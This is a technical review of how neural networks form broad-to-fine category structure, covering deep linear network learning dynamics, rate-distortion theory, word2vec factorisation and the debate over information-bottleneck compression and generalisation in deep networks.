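Learning in the deep network comes in stages because each layer's learning speed depends on the strength of the other layer. While both are weak, corrections are tiny even though the error is large. As the layers strengthen, they speed up each other's learning until little error remains. If the fine mode starts at one millionth of its final strength, it needs about 5.8τ to reach 10 per cent and then only 2.2τ to go from 10 to 90 per cent. A shallow network takes the same 2.2τ for that rise, but it reaches 10 per cent after about 0.1τ, however small its starting weights. Smaller initial weights therefore delay the rise in the deep network but don't slow it once it begins.

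Between transitions, the deep network makes systematic mistakes. In the four-item data, the first two modes each add a quarter to the prediction that a salmon can fly, because canaries fly and the network does not yet distinguish them from salmon. After learning both modes, the network predicts flying at a strength of one half for both animals. This is the average over the two, which a compressed code that merged them would also predict. The bird–fish mode later subtracts a half for the salmon and adds a half for the canary. Saxe and colleagues show that the total error never rises during this process and that shallow networks never make these temporary mistakes.

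### Why broad distinctions are usually stronger

Saxe and colleagues went beyond a handmade example by generating properties through a process resembling evolution. Each property starts at the root of a family tree with a value of +1 or −1 and has a small chance of changing sign at every branch. Items with a recent common ancestor therefore share more properties. They proved that the modes of such data follow the branches of the tree and that the singular values fall from the broadest branches to the narrowest.

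With two pairs of siblings and a 10 per cent chance of a change on each branch, the average product of two items' values is 0.64 for siblings and about 0.41 for items from different pairs. The squared singular values are proportional to 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.41 = 0.82 for the broad split and 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 for the split within a pair, so the broad mode's singular value is about 1.5 times as large.

Data with a different structure can reverse the order. If siblings had a similarity of −0.2 and items from different pairs had none, the figures would be 0.8 for the broad split and 1.2 for the fine one, so the network would learn the fine distinction first. Saxe and colleagues use negative similarities of this kind to explain why intermediate categories such as "bird", which Rosch called basic, might be easier to learn than broader ones. Rogers and McClelland had another explanation, based on how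 often people use each name. In a simulation with 21 living things, they presented basic-level names more often than broader or narrower ones. The network still separated plants from animals first, but it learned to produce the basic-level names earliest.

The modes also account for typicality. An item's coordinate vᵢ gives its position along a distinction such as bird against fish, and items with many of the properties common to birds lie further towards the bird end. Saxe and colleagues define typicality as this coordinate and prove that a more typical item produces a stronger response from the corresponding mode, so the network can rank a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin.

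Noise in the data can hide a category altogether. Saxe and colleagues consider a group of Kₒ objects that tend to share K_f features, within a larger set of Nₒ objects and N_f features. They define the group's coherence as

SNR × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f),

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more often the features occur inside the group than outside it. In their analysis, the network does not learn the category at all if its coherence is 1 or less. With 1,000 objects, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 objects and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, while one with 25 of each has only 0.49. The network can still reproduce the properties of the objects in the smaller group, given enough training and hidden units. But it has no single direction that corresponds to the category, because chance patterns in the rest of the data are stronger.

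### The same order from a shortage of bits

Rate-distortion theory predicts the same order for a different reason. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, a chapter of their textbook on information theory, work out the best code for a Gaussian quantity with variance σ² when the distortion is squared error:

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) for D up to σ², and 0 above that.

Each additional bit cuts the squared error to a quarter. If the allowed squared error is at least the variance σ², the code needs no bits, because always guessing the average already achieves an error of σ².

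Reverse water-filling is the best way for a code to divide its bits among several independent Gaussian components. The code sets a threshold λ, called the water level. Each component with a variance above λ gets enough bits to reduce its error to λ, and the rest get none. Lowering λ uses more bits and encodes components with smaller variances. For correlated quantities, the same rule applies to the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which are the variances along its independent directions.

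Suppose the linear network's inputs are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The fully trained network predicts Cx. Along a mode's property direction u, this prediction equals s times a Gaussian variable with variance 1, so its variance is s². Compressing the network's predictions under squared error is therefore a reverse water-filling problem with variances s₁², s₂² and so on. For the distinctions with s = 4 and s = 1, the variances are 16 and 1.

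| Total rate | Bits for the broad distinction | Bits for the fine distinction | Error left in the broad distinction | Error left in the fine distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 bits | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 bits | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The fine distinction gets no bits until the total rate passes 2 bits. Distinctions enter the code one after another, starting with the most useful, much as clusters split at critical values of β. Training has a similar threshold, which falls over time. By time t, the deep network has learned the modes whose singular value s is larger than about (τ/t) ln(s/ε). Both accounts therefore rank the modes by singular value and predict that the distinction between animals and plants comes before the one between birds and fish.

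This agreement depends on squared error, which produces a hierarchy because it counts how many properties the network gets wrong. Confusing a canary with an oak gets more properties wrong than confusing it with a salmon. If the relevance variable were instead each item's complete list of properties, the information bottleneck would separate all four items in the data at β = 1, because each list identifies its item. It separates words that share no contexts for the same reason. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) shows that the criterion also affects the best division of bits, which is qualitatively different from ordinary reverse water-filling when the reconstructed data must also resemble the original statistically.

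### Late learning or permanent loss

The two accounts predict different outcomes at the end of training. A linear network with enough hidden units and enough time learns every mode with a singular value above zero. In the Gaussian example, a code limited to 2 bits never represents the fine distinction, however long the optimization runs.

The linear network keeps the fine distinction even early in training. Without noise, the four items have distinct hidden vectors, which carry 2 bits about which item is present throughout training. Training changes only the distances between these vectors.

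Each mode contributes √a times the item's coordinate v to the hidden representation. In the fully trained four-item network, the squared distance is 2 between canary and salmon and 2.73 between canary and oak. Midway through training, when the bird–fish mode is still weak, canary and salmon have nearly identical representations. The clustering is therefore tightest partway through training and loosens as the network learns the finer differences.

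If a network places robin and sparrow close together at one point in training, it may not have finished learning the difference, or a limit on the rate may have removed it. Researchers can test this by continuing to train under the same conditions. The difference will grow if learning is unfinished. If the limit removed it, more training will not help, but relaxing the limit will. A linear probe provides further evidence because it may still detect a difference that is merely weak. Researchers have since tracked how categories form across training checkpoints of OLMo, an openly documented family of language models.

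Training often includes restrictions that make the accounts harder to separate. The simplest is early stopping, which ends training before the error reaches its minimum. In the example with s = 4 and s = 1, a network stopped at 1.5τ has learned almost all of the broad distinction and 17 per cent of the fine one. Longer training could have strengthened the fine distinction, but a sensitive probe may still find it.

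A narrow hidden layer has a more lasting effect. With only two hidden units, the four-item network can represent at most two modes. Squared error is lowest when these are the common mode and the animal–plant mode, which give canary and salmon the same coordinates. At the end of training the representation therefore carries 1 bit, and no probe can separate the two animals. They merge because the network has to predict the properties linearly with as little squared error as possible. Storage is not the limit, since two real-valued activations have room for four different items.

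Regularisation, which means adding a penalty or constraint that discourages complicated solutions, can also remove weak modes. A common form is weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Adding a penalty of strength γ to both layers changes the growth equation to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − γ − a).

A mode with s above γ now settles at s − γ, while a mode with s below γ shrinks towards zero. If γ is 2, the broad distinction settles at 2 and the fine one disappears. This closely resembles reverse water-filling, in which the reconstruction of a strong component has variance σ² − λ and a weak component gets no bits. In a shallow network, the same penalty would multiply every mode by 1/(1 + γ) and remove none. In a deep network, an ordinary training penalty can therefore act much like a rate limit, even though it contains no measure of information.

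### Word vectors built from co-occurrence counts

The four-item data are tiny and artificial, but similar mathematics describes how some programs learn word vectors from large collections of text. The program word2vec, released in 2013, gives each word a vector called an embedding. Training increases the inner product of two words' vectors when the words occur near each other and decreases it for randomly paired words. As with the nouns and verbs that Pereira and colleagues clustered, the semantic structure must come from which words occur together.

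*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2014 result by Levy and Goldberg. With no limit on the number of dimensions, the best inner product for words i and j is their pointwise mutual information (PMI), log[P(i,j)/(P(i)P(j))], up to the weights that word2vec gives to different word pairs. P(i,j) is the probability that the two words occur together, and PMI is positive when they do so more often than chance would predict.

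Learning word vectors is a form of matrix factorisation, because the vectors are trained so that their products reproduce a table with one entry for every pair of words. A table for 10,000 words can have up to 10,000 independent directions, but the vectors may have only 200 dimensions. Training can then produce only a low-rank approximation of the table, which keeps at most 200 directions and drops the rest.

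Karkada and colleagues wanted to know which directions survive. They simplified the word2vec loss and chose weights for the word pairs so that training became ordinary factorisation with squared error. The table to be approximated then has the entries

M(i,j) = [P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)].

If two words occur together twice as often as chance predicts, M is 0.67 and PMI, using natural logarithms, is 0.69. If they never occur together, M is −2 but PMI is minus infinity. A least-squares fit to PMI therefore uses much of its capacity on pairs that rarely occur together.

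From small initial weights, the simplified model learns the eigenvectors of M one after another. The variance of the embeddings along eigenvector k follows an S-shaped curve, reaching its eigenvalue λₖ in a time of about (1/λₖ) ln(λₖ/s₀²), where s₀² is the starting variance. The learning time in Saxe and colleagues' network has the same form. Because the model learns the eigenvectors in order, a small model that has finished training is equivalent here to a large one stopped early, with the same eigenvectors left out.

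Karkada and colleagues tested the simplified model on two billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. On a standard test of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to …", word2vec scored 68.0 per cent, the simplified model 65.1 per cent, and vectors from a direct least-squares factorisation of PMI 8.4 per cent. The growth of the directions also closely matched the theory, although those in word2vec itself mixed slightly during training. The experiment used one shared set of vectors for words and their contexts, and the models were far smaller than current language models.

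The first three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia. These distinctions are broad in the statistical sense, but they do not resemble the top of a taxonomy of living things. By the hundredth direction, the nearest words no longer formed an obvious topic. The order of learning therefore follows the strength of patterns in the text, and whether those patterns resemble human categories depends on what people write about.

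Unlike hard clustering, which merges words, dropping directions keeps the vectors for robin and sparrow different if they differ along any of the 200 directions that remain. The model loses only the differences that appear solely along the directions it leaves out, and some of that loss can be useful. Karkada and colleagues examined the difference vectors behind analogies, such as the one from "man" to "woman". As the model added directions, the part common to all pairs in an analogy first grew stronger relative to the noise and then weaker. Accuracy did not always fall with it, because the extra dimensions also spread the words out and left fewer wrong answers nearby. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that analogies already appear in the strongest directions, improve as more are included, and then level off.

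It is uncertain how far these results extend to larger networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the theory to networks of ReLU units, which are nonlinear because they output zero for negative inputs. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies similar equations to a simplified model that predicts the next token. With ordinary squared error, the model learns the strong directions first, but with a suitably weighted squared error it learns all directions at the same time. A change in the loss is therefore enough to remove the progression from broad to fine, which Saxe and colleagues called an "inevitable consequence" of deep learning on hierarchical data. Language models usually train with cross-entropy, also called logarithmic loss, and the exact solutions for squared error do not apply to it.

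## Whether networks compress during training (from 2015)

Ordinary training does not penalize a layer for the bits it keeps, so the compression account needs something else to lower the rate. In 2015 Naftali Tishby, one of the inventors of the information bottleneck, and a colleague at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem proposed that a good network compresses its input layer by layer. Two years later he and another colleague reported that the randomness of training steps produces this compression without any explicit penalty. Other researchers disputed the report, and much of the argument was about how to measure the information in a layer.

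### Layers as successive bottlenecks

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, treated a network as a chain. Each layer computes its output only from the layer before it, so information about the label Y that one layer loses cannot reappear in a later one. If Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the layers in order, then

I(X;Y) ≥ I(Z₁;Y) ≥ I(Z₂;Y) ≥ …

In their proposal, each layer should pass on what it receives about the label and drop the rest. They scored layer i by

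I(Zᵢ₋₁;Zᵢ) + β I(Y;Zᵢ₋₁|Zᵢ).

The first term is the number of bits the layer keeps about the previous layer, and the second is β times the label information lost in that step. This applies the information bottleneck objective to one layer at a time. Tishby and Zaslavsky compared moving up through the layers to lowering β, so an early layer might separate robin from sparrow while a later one keeps only "bird". They also suggested that the layers correspond to the critical values of β at which groups split.

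Tishby and Zaslavsky wanted networks to compress so that they would generalise, meaning perform well on inputs that were not in the training data. With n training examples, the label information measured on those examples can exceed the true value by an amount of order K|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of labels and K, the effective number of codes, is about 2^I(X;Z). Each extra bit of rate doubles K and therefore the possible overestimate. The formula only limits how large the error can be, so a network with a high rate loses the guarantee but may still generalise well. It therefore does not support Tishby and Zaslavsky's stronger conclusion that compression is "necessary for generalization".

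They illustrated the proposal with a hypothetical path through the information plane and saw no reason to believe existing training methods would reach the best point on it.

### Twelve points on a sphere

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured such paths in small networks. Each input was a pattern of 12 binary values, one for each of 12 points distributed uniformly on a sphere. All 4,096 patterns were equally likely, so H(X) was 12 bits. The network had to learn a yes-or-no label that did not change when the sphere was rotated. Patterns that are rotations of each other form 64 groups, and an ideal code needs to record only the group, which takes at most 6 bits. Labels were slightly random near the boundary between yes and no, so the input carried about 0.99 bits of information about the label.

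The networks had up to seven layers, with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. The neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens near −1 and 1. The final layer instead used a similar function that runs from 0 to 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the networks by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. They used a cross-entropy loss, with no weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

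To measure information, they divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins. Two patterns counted as the same representation if they fell in the same bin for every neuron in the layer. They calculated I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) over all 4,096 patterns during training, and repeated this for 50 networks with different starting weights and training samples.

With training on 85 per cent of the patterns, the layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data). Over thousands more epochs, the measured information about the input fell, while label information mostly kept rising. These became known as the fitting phase and the compression phase. The 50 networks followed similar paths and ended near the IB bound, with deeper layers matching lower values of β. Training on only 5 per cent of the patterns also produced two phases, but in the second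 the layers lost label information too, which looked like overfitting.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to gradient noise. Before about epoch 350, the average gradient was much larger than its variation between batches, so the weights moved steadily towards lower error. Afterwards the variation dominated, and the weights moved almost at random. They argued that this random movement, limited only by the need to keep the error low, leads to weights that preserve as little information as possible about the input. They also thought this explained why extra layers help. If the time needed to compress grows exponentially with the amount of compression, several layers that each compress a little will finish sooner than one layer that does all the compression. In their runs, a network with six hidden layers captured all the relevant information within 400 epochs, while one with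 a single hidden layer had not done well after 10,000.

The compression claim suggests that categories form differently than in the linear-network theory of Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli. In that theory, inputs start out close together and separate as the network learns finer differences. If networks compress, they first pick up detail and then merge inputs that lead to the same output. Both could happen in one network, which would separate inputs whose differences affect the output and merge those whose differences do not.

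### Saturated neurons and empty bins

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and obtained the same two phases (*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, 2019, an updated version of a 2018 conference paper). When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the measured information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, using a different method of estimating the information.

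A single neuron can show how tanh and binning can produce an apparent compression phase. Saxe and colleagues used a Gaussian input, but a finite version is easier to check by hand. Suppose a neuron receives one of eight equally likely inputs (±0.5, ±1, ±1.5 or ±2), multiplies it by a nonzero weight and applies tanh. Different inputs always give different outputs, so the output carries 3 bits about the input whatever the weight. The table gives the binned estimates. The bins divide the range from −1 to 1 for tanh and from 0 to 8 (the largest output in the example) for ReLU.

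| Weight | tanh, 10 bins | tanh, 100 bins | ReLU, 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.30 |
| 0.4 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.81 | 2.00 |
| True value at every weight | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With 10 bins and a weight of 0.1, the outputs for all four positive inputs fall in the bin just above zero. At a weight of 0.4, each input's output gets its own bin. Larger weights push the outputs towards the flat ends of the curve, and at a weight of 4 the outputs for the positive inputs are all between 0.964 and 1, in the last bin. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so the estimate rises and then falls, although the neuron never loses information. With 100 bins, the fall starts later. The ReLU neuron does lose information, because it outputs zero for all four negative inputs, but it loses the same information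 at every weight and its estimate never falls.

*Information Bottleneck*, a 2021 paper on exact measurements, reports that one response to the criticism was that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Saxe and colleagues replied that a better estimator would not settle the matter, because the network itself contains neither bins nor noise. Getting a finite number requires assuming one or the other, and different assumptions give different numbers. They also calculated the information exactly in linear networks, assuming a fixed amount of noise, and found that these networks did not compress either.

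Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, confirmed the effect of the activation function without using bins. They calculated the entropy of each layer in untrained networks with 1,000 neurons per layer as they increased the size of the random weights, assuming a very small amount of noise. The entropy rose and then fell with a bounded function similar to tanh, but only rose with ReLU.

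### Training without gradient noise

Saxe and colleagues tested the role of gradient noise by computing every update from the whole training set, which removes the randomness. The tanh networks compressed just as much as before, and the ReLU networks still did not compress. The change from steady to noisy gradients appeared in all the networks they trained with random batches, including those that never compressed.

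They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Random wandering would, at best, spread out the weights that different training runs reach. But the information a layer holds about the input depends on how uncertain the input remains once the activations of one particular trained network are known, so a wide spread of possible weights does not imply that any one network discards much of that information.

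These results rule out gradient noise as the explanation for the compression seen in 2017. Noisy training may still affect representations in other ways, since Saxe and colleagues compared only a few kinds of small network.

### Information that cannot change

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld et al., 2018) raised a more basic problem. The networks of 2017 are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations, and tanh is strictly increasing, so it never maps two numbers to one. Goldfeld and colleagues proved that under these conditions I(X;Z) is infinite if the input varies continuously and constant if the input has a finite set of values. In the continuous case, the activations determine the input to infinitely many decimal places, and each further digit adds to I(X;Z).

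The sphere task has 4,096 possible inputs, and even a layer of two neurons can give each one a different pair of real numbers. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that every layer of the network therefore carries all 12 bits about the pattern and all 0.99 bits about the label, both before and after training. On a correct information plane, all the layers would stay at the same point, and the movement in the published plots came from sorting the neurons' outputs into bins.

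A fall in a layer's bin count still means that many inputs have moved close together relative to the width of a bin. To study this effect, Goldfeld and colleagues built noise into the network's operation, which makes I(X;Z) finite and allows it to fall. In their networks, it fell because the hidden representations had formed clusters. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) credits them with the idea that these clusters correspond to the classes. It develops the idea geometrically by measuring how well a linear separator can tell the classes apart at each layer.

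Rounding on real computers complicates the theorem slightly. In the common 32-bit format, tanh of any number above about 9 is stored as exactly 1, so two strongly saturated inputs become identical. This loses information, but at a much finer scale than 30 bins between −1 and 1.

### Irrelevant inputs

The failure to find a compression phase with ReLU might have been due to the data. In the main linear experiments of Saxe and colleagues, every direction of the input carried the same amount of information, so there was little to gain from dropping any of them. Gabrié and colleagues trained networks on inputs that were mostly irrelevant to the label. They generated each input of 500 numbers from a hidden code of 100 numbers, plus a little noise, and the label depended only on the sign of the first number in the code.

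Information about the input now fell in every hidden layer for most of training, sometimes after a brief initial rise, in both a ReLU network and one with a bounded activation function. Both networks classified more than 99 per cent of new examples correctly. However, the fall was no greater in deeper layers, and Gabrié and colleagues wrote that its link with generalisation "remains elusive".

The method allowed training to change only the singular values of most weight matrices, which kept the calculation possible. It also assumed noise that was present in the measurement but not in the network, and its formula is proved only in special cases. The experiment shows that ReLU does not prevent compression, but it doesn't show how common compression is in ordinary networks.

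Saxe and colleagues had obtained a related result with a linear network given 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs. Information about the relevant inputs increased during training, while information about the irrelevant ones rose and then fell. The network was therefore discarding irrelevant detail while it was still learning the task, but a plot of total information would not have shown this because the total did not fall. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) accordingly reads Saxe and colleagues as rejecting a universal compression phase at the end of training, not compression as such.

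Later studies disagreed. Lorenzen and colleagues' *Information Bottleneck* (2021) sorts earlier experiments using a table from Bernhard Geiger's review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020). Six saw a compression phase, six did not, and nine had mixed results. One of the six that did not see compression was by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv (spelled Schwartz-Ziv in the 2017 paper) and Alex Alemi, who studied infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, for which the information can be calculated. Shwartz-Ziv's dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), includes both that paper and the one from 2017.

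Two approaches avoid the choice of bins. Lorenzen and colleagues studied quantised networks, whose activations take only a limited number of values. Because the rounding is part of the network, they could calculate the information exactly. According to *The learning phases in NN*, they saw compression consistently only in the output layer. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) used decoding models trained on the layers of convolutional networks, the standard type for images, and reports that networks with ReLU-type units do compress. A decoder's failure is weaker evidence of lost information than an exact calculation, because a better decoder might have succeeded.

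### Labels that leave nothing to chance

Artemy Kolchinsky, one of Saxe's co-authors, and other colleagues found a separate problem with applying the bottleneck to classifiers. In most image datasets each image has exactly one correct label, so the label Y is a function of the image X. A code that carries r bits about the label must then carry at least r bits about the image, and r bits are enough, because the code can contain the label part of the time and be blank otherwise. The IB bound is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1 up to H(Y) and flat after that.

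Along the sloping part, the IB objective is

r − βr = (1 − β)r.

The best r is zero when β is below 1 and H(Y), the complete label, when β is above 1. At β = 1, every point on the line is equally good. Changing β therefore makes the optimal r jump from zero to H(Y) without tracing the points in between.

A classification task with unambiguous labels therefore produces no hierarchy of splits, just as robin, sparrow, trout and salmon all separated at the same β once each word had its own contexts. If the labels are only "bird" and "fish", the optimal code merges robin with sparrow at every β above 1.

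Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby knew that the bound has a different slope at every point only if the input does not fully determine the label, so they added a very small amount of randomness to their rule. If both labels are equally common and the input carries 0.99 bits about them, a code that records only the likelier label uses 1 bit and already keeps at least 0.95 bits about the label. Further bits can add only a few hundredths of a bit of information about the label, so the bound is almost flat from 1 bit onwards. A layer can therefore lie just below the bound while keeping almost any amount of detail about the pattern.

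### Does compression improve generalisation?

Whatever the bins measure, Saxe and colleagues found that a compression phase was neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. Their tanh networks compressed and generalised well when they had plenty of data. With 30 per cent of the data, they overfitted but still compressed. ReLU and linear networks did not compress, yet some of them generalised well. A linear network trained on as many examples as it had inputs overfitted badly, although its information about the input changed in the same way as in linear networks that generalised well.

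Since then, theorists have looked for conditions under which compression guarantees generalisation. A low rate is not enough by itself. An encoder could memorise the training set, then output the stored label for every example it recognises and a random label for any other. With two labels, its code has at most 1 bit, so it looks highly compressed, but it does no better than guessing on new inputs. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, credit Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues with showing that the classical measure fails for encoders of this kind.

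Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) dealt with the problem by adding a second term. In the account that Yang and colleagues give, their bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data, grows with

I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S).

The first term is the information that a layer keeps about the input beyond its label. In a network that labels pictures "bird" or "fish", this includes whether a bird is a robin. The second term measures how much the encoder φ, the trained map from the input to that layer, depends on the training set S. It is zero for an encoder fixed in advance and large for one that has memorised its examples. Yang and colleagues call this result the first rigorous generalisation guarantee based on the information bottleneck.

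The guarantee assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and it limits the gap only when both terms are finite. A deterministic network with unrounded activations can make the first term infinite, and unrounded weights can make the second infinite. The guarantee is also one-sided, like the argument from 2015. Discarding information about whether a bird is a robin lowers the upper limit on the gap, but a network that keeps this information may still have a small gap.

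In practice, the two terms correlate with the gap. Yang and colleagues compared several measures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took the results for the information measures from Kawaguchi and colleagues, and used 540 networks of their own to evaluate a new measure. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the generalisation gap in loss. Rank correlation compares only the order of the networks, while linear correlation measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line.

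| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z), averaged over layers | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| I(X;Z\|Y), in the layer where it is smallest | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Information in all the weights about the training set | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| I(X;Z\|Y) plus the encoder term, in the layer where the sum is smallest | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Prequential regret | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Across this set of networks, those that kept more information about their inputs tended to have larger generalisation gaps, so compression was correlated with generalisation. But the networks differed in depth, batch size, weight decay and other settings, any of which could affect both. The information measures also rely on estimates that are difficult to make in very high dimensions.

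Yang and colleagues propose a measure, prequential regret, that avoids those estimates. It is based on a way of transmitting the training labels. The sender trains a network on the first part of the data and uses its predictions to encode the labels of the next block, then trains on both and encodes the following block, and so on for 40 blocks. The regret is the number of extra bits this takes compared with encoding all the labels with the final network. Yang and colleagues prove that its expected value is at least the length of a description of the weights, provided that the network fits its training labels well without memorising them too strongly. They could not check this condition directly. In a further test with 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, three networks that had barely learned the task had negative regret, which cannot be an upper limit on a length because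 a length is never negative.

This is compression of the weights and does not determine which inputs share a representation. Yang and colleagues show that a short description of the weights also limits the encoder term in the bound. But of the quantities in the table, only those based on I(X;Z) relate directly to fine distinctions between inputs.

### What a layer lets through

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well they could reconstruct a layer's input from its output, rather than measuring Shannon information. They used nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each convolutional layer, they sampled the small patches that the layer reads and fitted a linear decoder to rebuild each patch from the layer's output. Their measure, R², is the share of the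 variation in the patches that the decoder recovers, where 1 is perfect reconstruction.

In seven of the networks, R² fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers that read patches larger than a single position. Random weights produced much of this apparent progressive compression. Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones while leaving its inputs unchanged. Averaged over layers, trained weights changed R² by between −0.10 and +0.04 relative to random ones. The change was negative in 10 of 13 networks (the nine, plus four trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100), so learning made layers slightly more lossy on average in most networks. The best predictor of R² was the number of independent directions in which the patches varied, relative to the number of output channels. When a layer had enough channels, nearly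 everything could be recovered, whatever its depth.

Training had opposing effects on R² that partly cancelled out. Spiridonov and colleagues gave random weights the singular vectors of the trained weights, which set the directions a layer responds to, and R² rose in 11 of 13 networks. R² fell in all 13 when they copied the trained singular values, which set how strongly the layer responds in each direction. It also fell in all 13 when they adjusted the neurons to be active as rarely as in the trained network.

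These figures cannot show whether a network has lost the difference between a robin and a sparrow. R² gives most weight to the directions with the largest variation, and the shape of a beak may account for very little of that variation. The linear decoder also gives only a lower limit on what can be recovered, since wider nonlinear decoders recovered more from layers with a real shortage of channels. Each layer is compared with its own input, not with the original photograph, and an input patch that varies in only a few ways is easy to rebuild even if earlier layers have already lost most of the picture. In the last layer of one network design, VGG16, R² was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100. Random weights in that layer gave almost the same difference, so it came from what earlier layers had passed on.

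### Close together but still distinct

The best-supported part of the original claim that bears on semantic structure is that representations of inputs from the same class move closer together. This clustering explains the binned results of 2017 and the drop in information in networks with built-in noise. Later work on image classifiers found an extreme form of clustering called neural collapse, in which the representations of each class shrink almost to a single point.

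This is geometric compression, and it need not remove any information. Suppose the task is to tell positive inputs from negative ones. The tanh neuron with a weight of 4 clusters each class tightly, mapping the positive inputs to values between 0.964 and 1. A later neuron with its threshold at 0.98 can still separate the input 0.5 from the other three positive inputs. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would make that separation unreliable but leave the two classes easy to tell apart, much as in Rogers and McClelland's noisy network of plants and animals.

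Reversible networks are designed so that the input can be recovered exactly from the hidden layers. They show that a classifier need not discard any information until its last step. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* suggests that such networks gradually separate the relevant parts of the input from the irrelevant ones, which the final mapping to a label can then drop all at once. The bird's species could therefore still be recovered from every hidden layer of a network that only outputs "bird".

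## What classifiers discard within a class (2016 to 2026)

A perfectly compressed code for telling birds from fish discards the differences between species within each class, because the task doesn't require them. The central limitation of the compression account is that, in the ideal case, it explains why robins and sparrows are grouped together but also predicts that their representations are indistinguishable. Experiments on image classifiers show how close trained networks come to this ideal.

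### What the ideal code leaves out

Let Y be the label and S the subclass, here the species. The ideal code is the minimal sufficient statistic for Y. As Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023) note in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, every other summary that keeps all the information about Y determines it. When each picture has exactly one correct label, the label is itself such a summary, so it must determine the minimal code Z. Given the label, Z then has only one possible value and carries no information about anything else:

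I(Z;S|Y) = 0.

Splitting the rate into two parts leads to the same result:

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y).

The within-class information I(X;Z|Y) appears in Kawaguchi and colleagues' generalisation bound. The picture X determines the species S, so I(Z;S|Y) cannot exceed I(X;Z|Y), and a minimal code reduces both to zero. If robins, sparrows, trout and salmon are equally common, a code that identifies the species has a rate of 2 bits, one for the label (bird or fish) and one for the species within that class. The minimal code drops the second bit and predicts the label just as well.

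The result depends on the code being minimal. Ordinary training rewards correct labels, which require only a sufficient code, and in this example a sufficient code can have any rate from 1 to 2 bits. A real classifier could therefore erase the species, keep it in full, or keep part of it. The result also assumes that the picture determines the label, in which case changing β produces no hierarchy of splits.

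### Training with an explicit rate penalty

The most direct way to push a network towards the minimal code is to penalise its rate. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, found a loss that does this for images, where neither I(X;Z) nor I(Z;Y) is practical to calculate. Their encoder does not output a single code for a picture. It outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution and draws Z from it at random, and this built-in noise keeps the rate finite. The loss for a picture x with label y is

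average of [−log q(y|z)] + λ · D[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)].

The first term is the usual prediction loss, with q(y|z) the label probabilities from a second network, the decoder. The second is the KL divergence between the picture's code distribution and a fixed reference r, here a standard Gaussian. Its average over pictures is never less than I(X;Z), so reducing it limits the rate. The weight λ plays the part of 1/β. (Alemi and colleagues call it β, so in their paper a high β means strong compression.)

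A one-dimensional code illustrates how this loss can merge species. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. Suppose that robins have a mean of m + δ and sparrows, equally common, a mean of m − δ, with the same σ. The average of μ² is then m² + δ², so keeping the species apart adds δ²/2 nats to the average divergence. Moving both means to m removes this addition. With the simple linear decoder that Alemi and colleagues used for handwritten digits, the move also cannot raise the prediction loss, because that loss is a convex function of z. Merging therefore lowers the total loss, provided the encoder can learn to map the two kinds of picture to the same place.

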